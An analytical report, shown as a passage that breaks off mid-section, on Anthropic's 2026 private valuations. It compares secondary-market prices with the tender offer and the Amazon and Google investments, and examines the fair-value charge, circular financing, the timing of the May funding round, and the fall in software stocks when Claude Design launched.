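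Forge uses a model to calculate the published number, called the Forge Price, from the prices of funding rounds, completed secondary trades on Forge and other platforms, and indications of interest, in which possible buyers and sellers state a price without committing to it. Forge does not publish the formula, and it cautions that the calculation may use very few inputs. Forge Global's *Anthropic IPO* adds that the result does not necessarily match the price at which anyone could buy or sell.

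The model most likely stayed near $380 billion because of a shortage of approved trades. Forge's policy is to arrange sales only with a company's explicit consent, and according to Forge Global's *Anthropic Upcoming IPO*, by October Anthropic was allowing neither direct transfers nor investments through funds. If Anthropic was already refusing consent in the spring, Forge had no new completed sales of its own, and February's round was the last price it could confirm. But the model also uses indications of interest and other platforms' trades, which by late April were far above $264.57, so Forge must have excluded them or given them little weight. Rodriques was presumably describing those quotes. If so, both of Forge's figures were accurate but measured different things.

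The Forge model's figure of $264.57 is almost no use for estimating what buyers would pay in April. A holder who could reach Anderson's customers would not have sold at that price. Forge seems to have lost confidence in the figure too, because by 30 October its page listed Anthropic's Forge Price as "not yet available" while still rating trading activity in the shares as medium.

Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's tender priced at $350B. The market said $1T*, wrote on 7 May that "the Forge mark is at $1T" and treated that mark as the market's valuation of the company. The $1 trillion figure was an executive's description of the market, whereas Forge's published mark a week earlier was $388 billion.

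### What a price means when almost nobody sells

The main objection to the $1 trillion figure is that the price depends on how many shares are for sale, even if the company stays the same. Suppose that 100 investors each want $10 million of Anthropic shares. Ten would buy at a valuation of up to $1 trillion, forty at up to $800 billion, and fifty at up to $500 billion. If holders offer only $100 million of shares, they can sell them all to the first ten investors at $1 trillion. To sell $500 million of shares, they would have to accept a valuation of $800 billion, and to sell $1 billion, they would have to accept $500 billion.

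*To get into Anthropic right now, you need at least $25 million* (Garfinkle, 2026) quotes Christine Healey, a broker, who put demand for Anthropic shares at three to five times supply. Javier Avalos, Caplight's chief executive, told Garfinkle in September that he had seen about $1.5 billion of interest in Anthropic since the start of April, only about 0.1 percent of the valuation he was then quoting. The secondary price therefore doesn't show how many investors would join a full funding round.

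Dina (2026), in *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI*, goes further and argues that the lack of sellers was raising the price without any new revenue or product to justify it. This is too strong. Fortune reports that Anthropic's run rate crossed $47 billion in May, so there was plenty of new revenue. Holders were also reluctant to sell partly because they expected the shares to be worth more. Many employees had just declined to sell at a $350 billion valuation in the company's own tender offer, and they knew more about the business than most buyers did, so their reluctance is some evidence of value. But Anthropic's transfer rules also prevented willing holders from selling, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of the shortage came from those rules rather than from confidence.

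Smalera argues for taking the secondary price seriously. In a tender offer, he says, the buyers often already own shares and gain from a price that suits them, and a shareholder who thinks the price is wrong has no other bid to accept. He wrote this for Augment, which earns money from secondary trading, but he is right that supply did not meet demand at $350 billion, since employees held back from selling.

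The secondary market, however, falls further short of his standard than he acknowledges. He defines a real market as one where any buyer can bid against any seller, and he faults tender offers because pessimists cannot sell short (bet on a fall in the price). Buyers of existing Anthropic shares needed the company's approval or a vehicle that the company might refuse to recognize. Pessimists could not sell those shares short either, so the most optimistic investors set the price, and nobody could profit by betting that it was too high.

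Some of those investors were careless. Garfinkle found in May that people were wiring hundreds of thousands of dollars to brokers without checking that the shares existed, and that others were offering their homes in exchange for stock. That such people would buy at a $1 trillion valuation is poor evidence that Anthropic was worth that much. But they were only part of the market. The reported bid at $1.05 trillion came from a large fund, and by September buyers typically needed at least $25 million, which excluded most amateurs.

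The legal risk should have lowered secondary prices. A stake in a pooled vehicle usually carries no right to information about the company and no vote on its board, and Anthropic might declare the underlying transfer void, so a careful investor would pay less for it than for new shares bought from the company. Secondary shares do often sell at a discount. In Forge data that Zheng and Wilkins reproduce, the median trade was 45 percent below the last round's price for companies that last raised money in 2023, and level with it for companies that had raised in 2026. Anthropic at $1 trillion was 163 percent above its February round. If buyers did deduct, say, 10 percent for the legal risk, they would have valued the company at $1.1 trillion when pricing properly approved shares. It seems likelier that scarcity outweighed the discount, because investors who bought approved shares from Anthropic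 in May paid less than the late-April secondary price.

### How well the April prices held up

Caplight's valuation reached $1.2 trillion by July and about $1.4 trillion by early September. Comparing these figures directly with April's exaggerates the gain per share, because Anthropic had issued new shares. The May funding round valued Anthropic at $965 billion, or $589.01 a share, which implies 1.638 billion shares, 12 percent more than before. The table uses 1.466 billion shares for April and 1.638 billion afterwards, on the assumption that the platforms used the same counts.

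| Date | Source | Implied valuation | Price per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-April | Caplight | $688 billion | $469 |
| About 23 April | Forge's chief executive | $1 trillion | $682 |
| 28 May | Funding round | $965 billion | $589 |
| July | Caplight | $1.2 trillion | $732 |
| September | Caplight | $1.4 trillion | $855 |

The late-April price per share was 16 percent above May's, although the valuations, $1 trillion and $965 billion, were closer. Caplight's mid-April price was 20 percent below May's, and the $800 billion offers, which come to about $546 a share if that was a pre-money figure, were 7 percent below. Anthropic's sales grew considerably between April and the end of May, so a price that was right in April should have been somewhat below May's. The late-April price therefore looks more excessive than these percentages suggest, and the other two look more reasonable.

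The May investors may also have got a bargain, since Anthropic chose who could take part. Later trading fits this. In July, Anderson confirmed that sales were taking place at $1.2 trillion, though he told Business Insider that "it's rare to get a trade done because no one's selling" (Quartz, 2026). In September, Clara Vydyanath of the investment firm Underline Capital told Garfinkle that funds which already owned Anthropic shares were selling blocks of $20 million to $100 million, at valuations of $1.3 trillion to $1.4 trillion. Sales of that size are much better evidence than one broker's account of a few hours in April. The composite price for Anthropic in MSCI's *Private Company Insights*, a data service, also rose, by 29 percent in the 90 days to 3 August. The exact valuation remained uncertain, since Augment's estimate for around the end of June was $200 billion higher than Caplight's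 for about the same date.

Someone who paid $682 a share in late April therefore had a paper gain of about 25 percent by September, before fees, although the implied valuation had risen 40 percent. By then, Vydyanath thought Anthropic "feels overpriced". Her opinion could not be tested on a public market until the company listed. Its shares closed up 17 percent on their first day, according to The Information's *Why Anthropic’s VC Investors Aren’t Letting Go*.

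Before April, secondary prices had a mixed record of predicting the valuations in Anthropic's funding rounds. Avalos described July's $1.2 trillion as a rise of 550 percent in a year, which puts Caplight's valuation in July 2025 at about $185 billion. The funding round that September came at $183 billion, so the secondary price was almost exactly right, perhaps because traders had heard about the round. *What Anthropic's $350B round means for secondary pricing* (Smalera, 2026) reports that shares were trading at $150 to $175 before the next round, in early 2026. Investors in that round paid $259.14, at least 48 percent more. Caplight's price then caught up quickly. Its mid-April figure was up 75 percent in three months, which implies about $393 billion in mid-January, and by then the press was reporting the new round's terms. Traders have probably followed news of funding rounds at least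 as often as they have anticipated it.

The secondary market valued Anthropic above OpenAI in April, a month before the two companies' funding rounds did. In July, Caplight put OpenAI's secondary-market valuation at $908 billion, and Avalos counted about five prospective buyers of Anthropic for every two of OpenAI. But weak demand was a poor guide to OpenAI's next price. By 30 October, Forge Global listed a newer OpenAI round of $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 38 percent above Caplight's July figure.

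## Shares sold at a $350 billion valuation in the same months

While investors were offering to invest at an $800 billion valuation and brokers were quoting $1 trillion, buyers bought Anthropic shares at a $350 billion valuation in three deals that the company had approved. Employees sold shares in a tender offer that closed around the start of April. Amazon invested $5 billion on 20 April, and Google committed $10 billion on 24 April. Completed deals are normally better evidence of value than offers, but these three took their price from the February funding round.

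The $350 billion figure is the pre-money valuation from February, or $259.14 a share. The press kept using it instead of the $380 billion post-money figure, and that choice makes the gap between these deals and the offers look slightly wider than it was.

### The employee tender offer

Anthropic was planning the sale before the February round closed. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported on 4 February that some employees would be able to sell shares at a valuation of at least $350 billion, the figure then under discussion for the round. Buyers were ready to buy up to $6 billion of stock, or about 23 million shares at $259.14 each, which is 1.6 percent of the company.

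The buyers got fewer shares than they wanted because many employees kept theirs, Smalera reported. It is unclear how far the sale fell short. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) put the amount staff had cashed out at $14 billion, but that figure covers both Anthropic and OpenAI.

When buyers want more shares than holders will sell, the price normally rises. The tender's price was fixed, so the shortage of shares suggests that $350 billion was too low. Revenue growth also suggests this, since $350 billion was 25 times Anthropic's revenue run rate in February but less than 12 times by early April. Employees who could see sales climbing during March had good reason to wait, while the public learned of the $30 billion run rate only after the tender had closed.

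The refusals don't show how much more the shares were worth, since some employees may have held on simply because they expected a stock-market listing within the year, when they could sell more freely. Someone with 10,000 shares would have received $2.6 million in the tender, and the same shares were worth $5.9 million at the price of the May funding round. Smalera's claim that those who held were up "roughly three-fold in thirty days" slightly overstates the gain, because it compares valuations of $1 trillion and $350 billion, while the price per share had risen 2.6-fold.

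### What Amazon and Google bought

Amazon received nonvoting preferred stock for its $5 billion, according to Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to the securities regulator. EconoTimes found in the next quarter's report that this was Series G stock, the series Anthropic had sold in February. At February's main price, Amazon got about 19 million shares.

Google's $10 billion was in cash and also at a $350 billion valuation, according to Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). At the February price of $259.14 a share, that is about 39 million shares. Anthropic's implied share count rose by about 62 million between the February round and the eve of the May round, from 1.466 billion to 1.528 billion. Amazon's and Google's purchases at the February price would account for 58 million of those shares, which supports these figures.

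Both companies also promised more money, on different conditions:

| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Invested in April | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| Further money | Up to $20 billion | Up to $30 billion |
| What releases it | Amazon delivers computing capacity | Anthropic meets revenue and other targets |
| Form | Convertible notes, or common stock after a listing | Notes or shares |
| Linked right to buy shares | Up to $5 billion in future funding rounds | Up to $10 billion at the listing price |
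| Computing capacity | Up to 5 gigawatts | 5 gigawatts |

News reports described both companies' conditions as milestones, but Amazon itself has to meet the conditions on its $20 billion. None of that money was available at first. More becomes available as Amazon delivers capacity, and Anthropic decides whether to draw it. The arrangement ends 30 months after a listing. Google's money depends on Anthropic's performance. Alphabet (2026), Google's parent, describes a commitment to an unnamed private company that matches Google's commitment to Anthropic, with payments in stages through 2030.

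In return, Anthropic promised to buy large amounts of computing. Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet* put Anthropic's commitment to Amazon at $100 billion. The registration statement later gave a minimum of $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036. That averages $11 billion a year, compared with Anthropic's total run rate of $30 billion in April. Fortune (2026) compares the capacity from Google to five nuclear reactors, enough to power about four million homes. The spending promised to Google is harder to separate out. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, links to a count of $269 billion in computing contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft together. Subtracting Amazon's minimum leaves about $159 billion for Google and Microsoft.

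### Why the price was still $350 billion

Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) described the low price as a sign that Amazon had negotiated better terms than other recent investors. If the $800 billion offers were pre-money, they valued each share at about $546. At that price, Amazon's shares would have been worth $10.5 billion and Google's $21.1 billion, so the two companies together would have paid $16.6 billion less than the bidders were offering for the same number of shares.

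The lack of votes on Amazon's stock cannot explain a discount of more than half, because an outside shareholder's vote is worth little. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the founders' company 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters.

More plausibly, the computing was part of the bargain. Anthropic was short of computing capacity that spring, which an ordinary investment fund could not supply. Amazon's discount of $5.5 billion is 5 percent of the $110 billion that Anthropic agreed to spend with Amazon. A slightly lower price for computing, or earlier delivery, could have been worth that much to Anthropic.

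The parties may also have settled the price before it looked cheap. A contract for several gigawatts takes time to negotiate. If talks began in February or March, $350 billion was still the current valuation, and Anthropic had not yet announced the $30 billion run rate.

The filings better support the second explanation for the price itself. Amazon's shares belonged to the February series, which suggests that Anthropic extended the old round to include Amazon instead of valuing the company again. EconoTimes reports that, according to the registration statement, Google's agreement to buy shares at the listing dates from March 2026 and was linked to the larger financing. Google and Anthropic had therefore probably agreed on much of the deal weeks before the press reported the $800 billion offers. A related contract with the chip company Broadcom took effect on 31 March. The evidence of an early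 agreement is weaker for Amazon, whose quarterly report dates both its investment and the amended computing contract after 31 March and does not give a start date for the talks.

The filings also confirm that the investments were linked to the computing deals, most clearly in Amazon's case, where the funds are released when capacity is delivered. But they don't show that Anthropic got discounted computing in exchange for selling shares cheaply. Rijo reports that Anthropic blacked out the chip prices in the published contracts, so outsiders can't compare them with what other customers pay.

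On either explanation, $350 billion is a poor estimate of Anthropic's value in April. The price either predates two months of very rapid growth or was part of a computing contract, in which case we cannot judge it apart from the contract's other terms.

### The later money and the May round

The discount seems to have applied only to the first $15 billion, which Amazon and Google invested in April. When Anthropic announced its Series H round in May, it said the total included $15 billion of earlier commitments from hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud platforms, including $5 billion from Amazon. This $15 billion was separate from the April investment and was invested at a much higher price.

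Amazon's accounts list the two purchases separately, as $5 billion of Series G stock and $5 billion of Series H stock. The second used up part of the April promise:

$20 billion − $5 billion = $15 billion still available on 30 June

Google almost certainly supplied the other $10 billion. Alphabet's remaining commitment to the unnamed company was $20 billion on 30 June, exactly what a $10 billion purchase would leave of a $30 billion commitment. Fortune reported in July that Google had invested $13.3 billion and would invest up to $30 billion more, which appears to omit this purchase. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Google bought about $10 billion more in stock alongside the November listing, which reduced the remaining financing to $10 billion.

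The price Google would pay for shares under the rest of its commitment is less certain, because Anthropic also blacked out the revenue targets and several conversion prices. A conversion price is the amount of a note that its holder gives up for each share. Alphabet must have expected to pay close to the market price, or slightly more, because its accounts valued the commitment as a liability of $457 million. If Google could have invested its remaining $20 billion at $259.14 a share, it would have received stock worth about $45 billion at the May price. Even a one-in-ten chance of that $25 billion gain would have been worth $2.5 billion.

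### The $72.4 billion charge

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.75 billion for the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.3 billion. Of that loss, $72.4 billion (90 percent) was a non-cash charge for changes in fair value (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). The charge resulted mainly from the rise in Anthropic's own share price.

Take a $1,000 note that its holder can convert into shares at $20 each, which gives 50 shares:

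- When a share is worth $260, the note is worth 50 × $260 = $13,000.
- When a share is worth $590, it is worth 50 × $590 = $29,500.

The note is now worth $16,500 more than before, and if the company carries it at fair value, it must record that increase as a loss, though it pays no cash. When the holder converts, the debt disappears and the company issues 50 shares. The other shareholders bear the cost, because they give up part of the company for much less than it is now worth. A fully diluted valuation already counts those 50 shares, so subtracting the loss from it would count the cost twice.

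According to EconoTimes, the filing attributes the charge to convertible notes, derivative liabilities and SAFEs. Derivative liabilities are obligations whose cost depends on something else, such as the share price. A SAFE (simple agreement for future equity) gives an investor shares later in return for money now.

Amazon's older notes probably caused most of the charge. Amazon had bought $8 billion of them between 2023 and 2025, and had since converted some into preferred stock. At the end of March it valued the rest at $42.2 billion, of which $36.3 billion was gain, so they had cost $5.9 billion. If their value then rose in line with the share price, from $259.14 to $589.01, they were worth about $96 billion by the end of June, an increase of $54 billion. Amazon's figures also imply a gain of about $1.3 billion on its notes in the first quarter, for a total of roughly $55 billion, or three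 quarters of the charge. The estimate is rough because Anthropic may value the notes differently from Amazon.

The accounts also show roughly how favorable the old terms were. In the first quarter, Amazon converted notes that had cost about $0.4 billion into stock worth $4.9 billion. With shares at $259.14, that implies a conversion price of about $21. Forge's record of the February round includes shares sold at $20.93, which very likely came from old notes like Amazon's, although Forge lists fewer shares at that price than Amazon's figures imply.

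Rijo reports that the contracts cap Amazon's stake at 12 percent, which may be why Amazon kept so many notes. Nolan (2026), in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*, calculated that Amazon's notes and preferred stock were together worth $74.2 billion at the end of March. That is 19.5 percent of $380 billion, so converting everything would apparently have exceeded the cap.

The new notes that Amazon promised in April cannot have contributed, because the full $15 billion was still available to Anthropic in June. Broadcom had agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes, but in November Zinner still described that borrowing as only a possibility.

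Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, predicted a large charge before the filing appeared, on the principle that "the investor's gain is the issuer's charge". The principle works for the notes but not for the example given, a $12.3 billion gain that Amazon made mainly on preferred stock, because Anthropic's filing does not list preferred stock among the causes of the charge.

The charge follows from the price that investors paid in May, so it is neither a sign that the business was failing nor separate evidence that it was worth $965 billion.

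### Whether the suppliers were paying themselves

Critics saw these investments as circular. Amazon gives Anthropic $5 billion for shares, Anthropic pays Amazon for computing, and Amazon reports the payments as sales. If suppliers create their own demand this way, their sales make the AI business look healthier than it is. Axios wrote "The AI financing circle keeps circling" when Google's deal became public. Fortune pointed out in July that Anthropic's spending flows into Google's cloud business, whose 82 percent growth investors were watching closely.

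A related complaint concerns Alphabet's and Amazon's profits. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that $28.7 billion of Alphabet's $62.6 billion quarterly profit came from raising the value of its holdings in private companies, mainly Anthropic. Amazon recorded a $16.8 billion gain on Anthropic in the same quarter. Fortune called that more than half of Amazon's pre-tax profit, but it was 42 percent of the $39.8 billion reported in Amazon's accounts. For the next quarter, Amazon's *Net sales increased 20% year-over-year* (2026) reports $53.4 billion of non-operating income, mostly from Anthropic.

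These paper gains are weak evidence of how well Amazon's own business was doing, but Amazon did not create them by overpaying for Anthropic's shares in April. It bought at a price already reflected in its accounts, and most of the second-quarter gain came later. Amazon's report, as quoted by AllMind, attributes $50.5 billion of that gain to price changes in Anthropic's funding rounds, and outside investors supplied most of the money in the May round.

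The best reply to the main criticism is that Anthropic was receiving far more money from its customers than from its suppliers. Even if Amazon invests the full $25 billion it promised in April, that will cover only 23 percent of Anthropic's minimum spending with Amazon. Anthropic earned more than $25 billion from customers in the six months to September. Amazon also didn't need to fund a customer to create demand for its computers. Gerut (2026) reported in *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* that even this spending would leave Amazon without enough capacity to meet demand.

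The criticism fits Broadcom better. Its notes can be used only to pay rent on the chips Anthropic leases from Broadcom, and the contract forbids paying out the money in cash. Unpaid interest of at least 9 percent a year is added to the debt. Broadcom can therefore record rent that Anthropic has not yet paid in cash. Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock in November.

In April the suppliers paid less than half of what other investors were offering, so the circular financing gives no reason to suspect that their price was too high. Circular financing usually raises that suspicion because a supplier can afford to overpay for shares if it recovers the money through sales. The spending Anthropic promised is still a reason to lower an estimate of its value, because it added to the costs that Anthropic would have owed even if sales had stalled. If sales had been weak, Anthropic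 might also have missed out on further money from Google, which depended on revenue targets.

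## Why Anthropic did not take the offers

Anthropic gave no public reason in April for not accepting the offers. Commentators outside the company guessed that week that it had enough cash, wanted to avoid dilution, was about to list its shares, or expected a higher price. Most of these reasons help explain why Anthropic could wait, but they don't easily explain why it was weighing offers above $900 billion two weeks later. The best-supported reason came out in May, when the Financial Times reported that Krishna Rao, the finance chief, had deliberately delayed a round until several computing deals were in place.

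### What Rao and Amodei said, and what others guessed

Rao told the venture capitalist Patrick O'Shaughnessy in a podcast interview that spring that he spent 30 to 40 percent of his time buying computing capacity, and that "if you buy too much, you go out of business", according to Outlook Business. He added that a company that buys too little cannot serve its customers or keep up with the best models. DIGITIMES Asia's *Inside the strategy of Anthropic's CFO as AI spending surges* reports that Dario Amodei had given a similar warning about misjudging future needs.

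These remarks do not mention the offers, but they make the Financial Times' account more plausible. Until Anthropic knew how much computing capacity it would buy, and on what terms, it could not know how much money to raise. More money alone would also not have secured all the capacity it wanted. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports that Anthropic had at times wanted more computing than cloud providers were willing to supply.

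The dates also fit the Financial Times' account of a deliberate delay. The computing deals became public between 6 and 24 April, and on 29 April Bloomberg Law reported that Anthropic had begun considering a new funding round. However, the Financial Times' account appeared while Anthropic was raising money, and a deliberate delay reflects better on the company's finance chief than a change of mind would.

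The commentators had less information. *Anthropic shrugs off VC funding offers valuing it at $800B+, for now*, a TechCrunch article, observed that startups aren't always interested in selling more shares. The newsletter of Augment, the share-trading platform, said the "most plausible read" was that Anthropic did not need the money and that a new round could complicate a listing. In the same newsletter, Smalera (2026) suggested that the company might expect its bargaining position only to improve. Augment benefits if readers expect private shares to rise.

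### How much cash Anthropic had

Anthropic did not publish its cash balance in April, but its later accounts allow an estimate. On 30 June it held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to The Next Web's report on the filing. Subtracting what came in after mid-April gives:

$131.7 billion (30 June) − $65 billion (May round) − $15 billion (Amazon and Google in April) − $3.5 billion (cash from the business) = about $48 billion

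This assumes that the May investors had paid in full by the end of June, that Anthropic did little other borrowing or repaying, and that the business generated its cash after mid-April. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts the June total at $122 billion, which would lower the April estimate to just under $40 billion. Mowshowitz gives $131 billion, so the higher total is probably right. By either estimate, Anthropic had more money in mid-April than the whole February round brought in.

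Tully reports that Anthropic's operations generated $3.93 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, and that capital spending took only $482 million of it. Franzen notes that Anthropic attributed the improvement partly to the timing of customers' payments and its own bills, so some of this cash may have been owed to suppliers. Outsiders had thought the company was spending its money quickly. On 30 April, The Deep Feed's *Anthropic's $900B valuation* (2026) put its cash losses at $6 billion to $12 billion a year, though even at the higher rate, $48 billion would have lasted four years. By Mowshowitz's count, in June the company still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised in its lifetime.

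Anthropic was also due to receive more money from Amazon and Google. valley.town's *Compute 파워가 전부다*, a Korean summary of Rao's interview, says he had raised about $75 billion since joining Anthropic and another $50 billion was due from the two companies. The summary understates Anthropic's run rate tenfold, but its funding figures are consistent with other evidence. On 20 April, DIGITIMES Asia reported that Rao had raised roughly $60 billion, and the $15 billion invested that month brings the total to $75 billion. The $50 billion matches the most that Amazon and Google had promised to add, although that money came with conditions.

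Anthropic therefore did not urgently need the bidders' money. This made it safe to wait, but it cannot have been the main reason, because the company raised $65 billion six weeks later, when it had even more cash.

### How much dilution waiting avoided

A round dilutes existing owners by the share of the company that goes to new investors:

new investors' share = new money ÷ (pre-money valuation + new money)

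The table applies the formula to the February terms, the April offers and the later price of $900 billion, treating the $800 billion as a pre-money valuation.

| New money | Pre-money valuation | New investors' share |
|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $350 billion | 7.9 percent |
| $30 billion | $800 billion | 3.6 percent |
| $30 billion | $900 billion | 3.2 percent |
| $65 billion | $800 billion | 7.5 percent |
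| $65 billion | $900 billion | 6.7 percent |

The April offers already provided most of the benefit of a higher price. Raising $30 billion at an $800 billion valuation would have diluted existing owners less than half as much as raising the same amount had in February, and a $900 billion valuation would have reduced the dilution by only another 0.4 percentage points.

The last two rows compare the May round with raising the same sum on the April terms. Someone who owned 1 percent of Anthropic beforehand would have been left with 0.925 percent on the April terms, compared with 0.933 percent after the May round. At the May valuation, the difference is worth about $75 million, or 0.8 percent of a $9 billion stake.

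Even this may overstate the gain, because Anthropic issued about 62 million shares between the two dates, mostly to Amazon and Google. As a result, the price per share rose by only 8 percent, from about $546 to $589, while the pre-money valuation rose by 12.5 percent. Raising $65 billion took about 110 million shares at the May price and would have taken about 119 million at the April price. The difference is about half a percent of the company.

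The investments by Amazon and Google are also hard to reconcile with a strong wish to avoid dilution. The two companies paid $15 billion at February's share price for about 3.8 percent of Anthropic. At $800 billion, the same money would have bought 1.8 percent. Existing owners therefore gave up two extra percentage points to complete the computing deals, more than twice the dilution they avoided by waiting until May. Anthropic had probably settled at least Google's price before the offers became public, but it still went ahead with the sale.

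Anthropic may have expected its valuation to rise much more than it did. Its run rate passed $47 billion in May, up from $30 billion in early April. If investors had kept paying 27 times the run rate, the company would have been worth about $1.25 trillion, and raising $65 billion would have diluted existing owners by 4.9 percent. Investors instead paid about 19 times the run rate, not counting the money they put in, so the valuation rose more slowly than revenue. Anthropic sold anyway, which suggests that it was not holding out for the highest price it thought possible.

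### The planned listing

Anthropic had discussed going public as soon as October, and raising a private round shortly before a listing carries some risk. If the shares start trading below the private price, the newest investors lose money and the company looks overvalued. If they start far above it, the company has sold shares too cheaply in the private round.

Despite these risks, Anthropic went ahead with a new round in May, when the listing was closer. It announced the round on 28 May and confidentially submitted a draft registration statement four days later. Anthropic (2026) said the submission gave it "the option to go public" once the regulator had finished its review. A draft takes time to prepare, so the company was probably working on the listing and the round at the same time.

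The listing may still have affected the timing. A company that wants only one more private round before going public has some reason to wait until it has more sales to show. The listing would also raise money, which SiliconANGLE (2026) expected to help pay for computing. But in April that money was at least six months away, and a fall in the market could have delayed it further.

### The case for accepting at once

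Anthropic's large spending promises were the most obvious reason to accept. Tech & Business' *Anthropic reportedly declines VC offers valuing company at $800 billion* listed $50 billion for data centers and $30 billion for Microsoft, a total of $80 billion, well above the estimated $48 billion in cash. Less than a week later, Anthropic promised Amazon more than $100 billion over ten years.

Most of this money was not due soon. Anthropic's capital spending in the first half of the year was about 1 percent of the $50 billion it had promised for data centers, and DIGITIMES Asia reports that the capacity from Google and Broadcom would not start arriving until 2027. Anthropic could also pay for chips without immediately selling shares. Broadcom, for example, had agreed to accept $42 billion of notes. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a later deal of roughly $36 billion, arranged by Apollo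 and Blackstone, in which a separate company would borrow to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic.

Anthropic's long-term spending commitments gave it good reason to raise a lot of money, but they did not make mid-April a better time to do so than late May. By early November, its purchase commitments and leases had reached about $895 billion, according to Rijo. A week earlier, Tully counted $630 billion in the seven largest computing contracts and found that Anthropic could not cancel 70 percent of it. Williams concludes that Anthropic needs hundreds of billions of dollars in yearly revenue to recoup this spending. The $65 billion from the May round was about 7 percent of the November total.

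The dispute with the US Defense Department was a more immediate danger. According to Outlook Business, it began with a disagreement over an AI safety guardrail, and the department raised concerns that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk. If other government suppliers had become wary of using Claude, Anthropic could have lost far more business than the department's own. The bidders knew about the dispute when they offered to invest at an $800 billion valuation. They could still have withdrawn if it had worsened, but Anthropic would have kept any money it had already received.

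Investors could also have lost enthusiasm for AI companies generally. Some of OpenAI's backers were questioning its $852 billion valuation in the same week. Rao had seen how quickly financing can become difficult. He was at Airbnb when the pandemic stopped most travel, and helped it secure $2 billion in emergency funding.

To illustrate this risk, suppose that Anthropic wanted to raise $65 billion and that waiting could lead either to a pre-money valuation of $900 billion or to a fall back to $380 billion. Raising the money at $380 billion would dilute existing owners by 14.6 percent, which is 7.1 percentage points more than at $800 billion. At $900 billion, the dilution would be only 0.8 points less than at $800 billion. Waiting would therefore reduce expected dilution only if the chance of a fall was below about one in ten. If Anthropic expected the higher valuation to be $1.25 trillion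 instead, that threshold would be about one in four.

The example exaggerates the danger, because a company with $48 billion in cash would not have had to sell shares right after a crash. It could have bought less computing and waited for the price to recover, though this would have slowed its growth somewhat. But the example also leaves out the possibility that investors would have refused to invest $65 billion at any acceptable price.

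Anthropic could have reduced the risk by taking some of the money early. Suppose it had raised $30 billion in April at $800 billion and the other $35 billion in May, at a pre-money valuation of $930 billion to reflect the extra cash. Existing owners would have given up 7.1 percent in total, compared with 6.7 percent in the actual round. The difference was worth about $3.6 billion at the May valuation. That is a high price for six weeks of insurance, though perhaps a reasonable one for a company whose largest costs were fixed and whose customers could leave. Two negotiations would also have taken more of Rao's time while he was completing the computing deals.

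### Whether Anthropic declined or waited

It is more accurate to say that Anthropic waited than that it declined the offers. In mid-April the company had reportedly not ruled out a new round, and by the end of the month it was considering offers. It had not yet accepted any, and its deliberations were at "a very early stage", according to Bloomberg Law. Anthropic may have turned away individual investors who proposed terms in April, but no such investor has been identified.

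Saying that Anthropic "waited" may overstate how firm its plan was. It may have had no intention of raising money in mid-April and changed its mind when investors offered more. Without the Financial Times' report, the public record would fit that account almost as well as a deliberate delay. The report and the order of the computing deals make a deliberate delay more likely. Anthropic had enough cash to wait, and its rapid sales growth made waiting attractive.

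If Anthropic delayed mainly to finish those deals, its not accepting the offers is weak evidence that it thought $800 billion was too low. It might have turned down $900 billion that same week for the same reason. The $900 billion pre-money valuation it accepted in May is better evidence of the price it was willing to take, but by then it had higher sales and more computing capacity under contract.

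## The fall in software stocks on reports of an Anthropic design tool

On 14 April 2026, the day the $800 billion offers were first reported, The Information reported that Anthropic was preparing an AI tool for designing websites and presentations. Shares in Figma, Adobe, Wix and GoDaddy, which sell design or website-building software, fell that day. Figma and Adobe fell again when Anthropic launched the tool three days later. Most people trading these shares owned no part of Anthropic, so they had less reason than its shareholders to exaggerate its prospects.

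### The report and the launch

The Information relied on one unnamed person, according to Ashraf's *ADBE, WIX, FIG, GDDY Stocks Fall* (2026). That person expected the tool to launch as soon as that week, alongside the Opus 4.7 model. An Anthropic spokesperson declined to comment, according to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic Launches New Product Again* (2026).

Accounts of the first day's falls differ, probably because they use prices from different times of day. AllMind's *Figma and Wix shares tumble as Anthropic targets AI web design market* reports falls of 6 percent for Figma, 4.7 percent for Wix, 3 percent for GoDaddy and 2.7 percent for Adobe. Ashraf, writing eleven minutes before the market closed, reported that all four were down 2 to 3 percent. Figma closed 4.0 percent lower, after falling as much as 7.9 percent during the day, according to Twelve Data's *Historical data* (2026). Claw Times,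 a small news site, dates the decline to Monday 13 April, but Figma rose 5.6 percent that day.

Anthropic released the tool, Claude Design, on Friday 17 April. Anthropic says it turns a written request into a first version of a prototype, slide deck or web page, which the user revises through conversation, comments or direct edits. It can read a company's code and design files to apply the company's colors and fonts, and it can pass a finished design to Claude Code to build. MacRumors' *Anthropic Debuts Claude Design for Creating Prototypes, Pitch Decks, and Mockups* (2026) distinguishes it from image generators such as Google's Nano Banana. Existing paid plans included it, so Anthropic would earn money from it mainly through extra usage and new subscriptions.

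Figma's shares had been up as much as 5.6 percent that day, but after Anthropic launched Claude Design they were down 6.4 percent, at $19.03, according to Reuters' *BUZZ-Figma slides after Anthropic unveils Claude Design* (2026). Adobe's shares went from a gain of as much as 2.4 percent to a loss of 0.7 percent. Figma closed down about 7 percent and Adobe 1.5 percent, according to TechCentral.ie's *Figma and Adobe shares fall after Anthropic releases design tool* (2026).

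### Figma's fall compared with the market

A share can fall because the whole market is falling, or rise less than it would have without some bad news. Analysts therefore subtract the market's move on the same day and call the remainder the abnormal return:

abnormal return = change in the share price − change in the market

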